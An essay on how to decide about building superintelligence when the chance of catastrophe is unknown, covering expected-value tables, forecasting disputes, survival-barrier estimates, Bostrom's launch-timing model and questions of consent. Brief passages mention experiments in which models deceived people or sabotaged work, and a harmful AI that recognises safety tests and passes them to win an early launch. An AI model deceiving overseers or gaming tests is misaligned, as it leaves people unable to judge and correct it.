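Nobody knows the chance of harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), people disagree about how an AI catastrophe could happen and about the numbers needed to estimate its likelihood. Most analyses therefore describe scenarios instead of calculating probabilities, which makes it hard to use them to choose between policies.

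If we know only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 50%, the expected value of building the AI could be anywhere from 8.9 at 1% to −45 at 50%. The table compares building with the alternatives, assuming that waiting reduces the payoff by 2 and reveals the AI's character.

| How someone treats the range | Build now | Never build | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst (50%) | −45 | 0 | 3 |
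| Treat every percentage as equally likely (average 25.5%) | −18.1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Average the orders of magnitude (about 7%) | 2.2 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Assume the best (1%) | 8.9 | 0 | 7.9 |

Two people could accept the same range of 1% to 50%, each take an average that looks reasonable, and disagree about whether building the AI is better than never building it. The ordinary average is 25.5%. Someone who thinks in multiples would choose about 7%, because it is about seven times 1% and about a seventh of 50%. The evidence about AI doesn't determine which average to use.

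Waiting is the best option in every row except the last, where it is only 1 worse than building now. So people who can't agree on a probability may still agree to wait for more information, if the delay does little harm and they will learn something from it.

### Whether forecasts should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they think is only a guess when neither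 data nor theory supports it.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting events such as elections, put it at 0.38%.

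We can't settle how likely extinction is by trusting the forecaster with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was the worse forecaster. A good record on elections therefore doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a one-in-a-million chance.

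This is a strong argument against relying on any particular figure, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought the policies should also do so if the risk is high.

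Forecasters point out that words such as "negligible" are estimates too, only vaguer. But people can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

A better reason to use numbers is that they can commit people to claims we can check. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but says she would raise it to 5% if AI helped attackers shut down a country's power grid. To be consistent, she must think the chance of such an attack is at most 2%, since 2% of 5% is 0.1%. If one happened, we would have some reason to trust her judgement less.

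Forecasts can also change as events unfold. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But those forecasters had fresh evidence and soon learned whether they were right, which won't be true of forecasts of extinction.

Decision-makers often have to act without good statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had too few past launches to calculate the risk from, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, and anyone who makes it is relying on a judgement about the risk, even if they don't give a number.

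Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor raised a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and we were sure we could deflect it, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. A low forecast of the risk from AI may likewise assume that people will take precautions, in which case it can't show that the precautions are unnecessary. To choose a policy, we need to compare the risk if we adopt it with the risk if we don't.

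### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If people did build it, its goals might lead it to spare us, or we might be able to detect and disable any AI with the goal of destroying us. Humanity survives if any one of these four barriers holds. Cappelen and colleagues use "survive" loosely, so a future in which people lived on but could no longer make meaningful choices would not count as survival.

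For each barrier, they estimate how likely it is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and then multiply the estimates. If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is 0.01%, and at 90% each, it is about 66%. Modest disagreements about the barriers therefore lead to much larger ones about the overall risk.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, because each barrier faces serious problems. A lower estimate requires a lot of confidence in those barriers. Someone who is 80% sure that nobody will ever build extremely powerful AI must also be more than 75% sure that its goals or our oversight would save us if somebody did.

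One of Caplan's readers did almost the same calculation in 2016 and reached the opposite conclusion. He gave each of Yudkowsky's four claims at most a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and decided we probably had nothing to worry about. Whether 6% is worrying depends on the stakes and the alternatives. In the bet above, building the AI at a risk of 6.25% is better than never building it, but waiting to learn its character would be better still if the loss from delay were less than 6.25.

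Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that giving each barrier a 50% chance of working is too optimistic because the barriers overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AIs may be to use other AIs, which would work only if those AIs had good goals. Suppose half of oversight's chance of success depends on this. If AIs turned out to have bad goals, oversight would then have a 25% chance of working, and the total risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If a third of oversight's chance depended on well-behaved AIs and another third on a successful ban, the total risk would be 10.4%. At either level of risk, building the AI in the bet would be a losing choice.

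As Grossi accepts, the formula already allows for this overlap, because it uses the probability that oversight will work once the other barriers have failed. He gives a good reason to put that probability below 50%. He also points out that trying to build one barrier can weaken another. After several nuclear accidents, research funding largely disappeared, which he suggests delayed safer reactors. A failed attempt to ban AI might similarly leave people less able to oversee it.

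In a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Dung objects that their method tends to overestimate the risk because it can miss ways of surviving. For example, many superhuman AIs with bad goals might keep one another in check, so that none could take over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight. Dung answers that classifying it this way helps only if people considered the possibility when they estimated oversight's chance of success.

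Grossi shows how much such omissions could matter. One more barrier with a 50% chance of working would cut the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and four more to 0.39%. But nobody knows how many unknown barriers there are or how likely each is to work. We could make the estimated risk as low as we liked by adding imaginary barriers, much as we could change the share of kind goals by dividing up the list differently.

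Dung suggests treating the result as an upper limit. To get a lower limit, we could add up the chances of the specific ways AI might destroy us, since we will probably miss some of those too. Using both limits is sensible, and if the lower one came out above the upper one, we would know we had made a mistake. But both limits depend on our estimates, so someone who is too confident about oversight will get an upper limit that is too low.

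### Small probabilities and enormous losses

If a tiny chance of disaster is enough to justify stopping AI, it might justify stopping almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about counting everyone who might ever be born among the victims of extinction, because even a minute risk would then outweigh every other concern.

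As the published version of *Big bang, low bar* says, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. The same is true in the bet, where raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 lowers the limit from about 9% to 0.1%. The mugger exploits this by inventing an enormous loss without giving any evidence. Arguments about AI need not depend on enormous losses, because in the original bet a loss ten times the gain was enough to rule out building at a risk of 10%.

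*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the mugging objection by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks those figures are invented. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is tiny either. Experiments in which models have deceived people or sabotaged their work also provide at least some evidence of the risk, whereas the mugger has no evidence for his claim.

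*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks philosophers who dismiss the danger whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. It argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* makes the same claim, and a critic replied that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given decade. That would be a reasonable starting point if we knew nothing about the decade, but we know that companies are now trying to build superintelligence.

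Critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts governments from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and the loss of privacy. One version of this objection is that such talk increases hype and investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that it does, and pointed out that extra investment could help with both present and future harms.

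### The burden of proof

In October 2025 many public figures signed a statement that puts the burden of proof on the builders of superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* puts their number at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

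We already treat new medicines this way. A company can't sell a drug just because nobody has proved it harmful, and a regulator who refuses to approve it isn't claiming that it is harmful. But the statement doesn't specify how safe a superintelligence would have to be. If the standard is certainty, no builder could meet it, because no finite number of tests can guarantee what an AI will do next.

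Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good principle for most technologies, but a company that launches a superintelligence because it believes the machine is safe exposes everyone to the effects, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

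Some people who call the danger speculative make speculative predictions themselves. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. She added that she didn't believe a superintelligence would fail to care about our values. She may be right, but that prediction needs evidence too.

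Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, not just criticise arguments that it won't. Dung thinks neither side's view is the default, and that each should be confident only if it has strong arguments. He is right about what people should believe, but when they have to act before anyone has such arguments, it also matters which mistake they could correct. A government can lift an unnecessary ban, although some people may have died in the meantime, but nobody can reverse extinction.

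### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He thinks a superintelligence that treated us well could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to a risky operation on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill him. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because, he says, we will all die anyway if we don't build one.

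His simplest calculation considers only the life expectancy of people now alive, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence made everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below one third.

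The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research continues, waiting can make a launch safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In a simplified version of his reasoning, the risk is 20% and another year of research would reduce it by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 82%, which is a relative gain of 1 in 40. In his model, each person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If the risk started at 50% and fell at the same rate, it would take almost nine years to reach 20%, and waiting that long would be worthwhile.

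The full model also allows for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. In most cases the model's best option is to launch immediately or within a few years, unless the risk starts very high. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system, so he tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

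His model overstates the risk of dying during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. The model's 1 in 40 chance is 2.5%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the lower figure is accurate only for the next few years. But if we used it in the simplified version, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 7%, instead of 20%.

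Bostrom also models safety tests in which an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. These tests can identify a terrible system but are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Developers do best to launch soon if an AI keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A harmful AI that recognised the tests could therefore pass them all to get an early launch.

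A pause could also backfire. Companies might move their work to less careful countries, governments might exempt military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

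### Who may accept the risk

Unlike a heart patient who can refuse an operation, people cannot opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thinks builders should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in Bostrom's model. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and not accept even 1%.

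Häggström also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only the interests of people now alive, and a reply to critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes this as one possible part of a more complete view. Anyone who also cares whether humanity continues should accept much less risk, because the loss from extinction would be far greater than the deaths of everyone alive today.

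Polling offers some evidence of what the public wants. A reader of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an online post about the call for a ban, quoted a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI until a safety condition had been met, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A poll isn't a vote, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned cures for cancer and ageing, but this one doesn't support a company's claim to already have public consent.

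People also have different interests in the timing of a launch. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. The builders may want to launch earliest. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept a higher risk. Suppose the founder of an AI company would gain 50 from winning the bet above, instead of 10, and lose the same 100 as everyone else if it failed. She would have reason to build at any risk below one third, although the limit for everyone else would still be about 9%.

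Even a majority vote would leave out children and people not yet born, and would allow the majority to risk the lives of those who voted against. Refusing to build a superintelligence also affects people who haven't agreed to the refusal, such as a dying woman who would willingly take the risk. But we don't usually think that a patient may make her neighbours share the risks of her operation, even if she will die without it.
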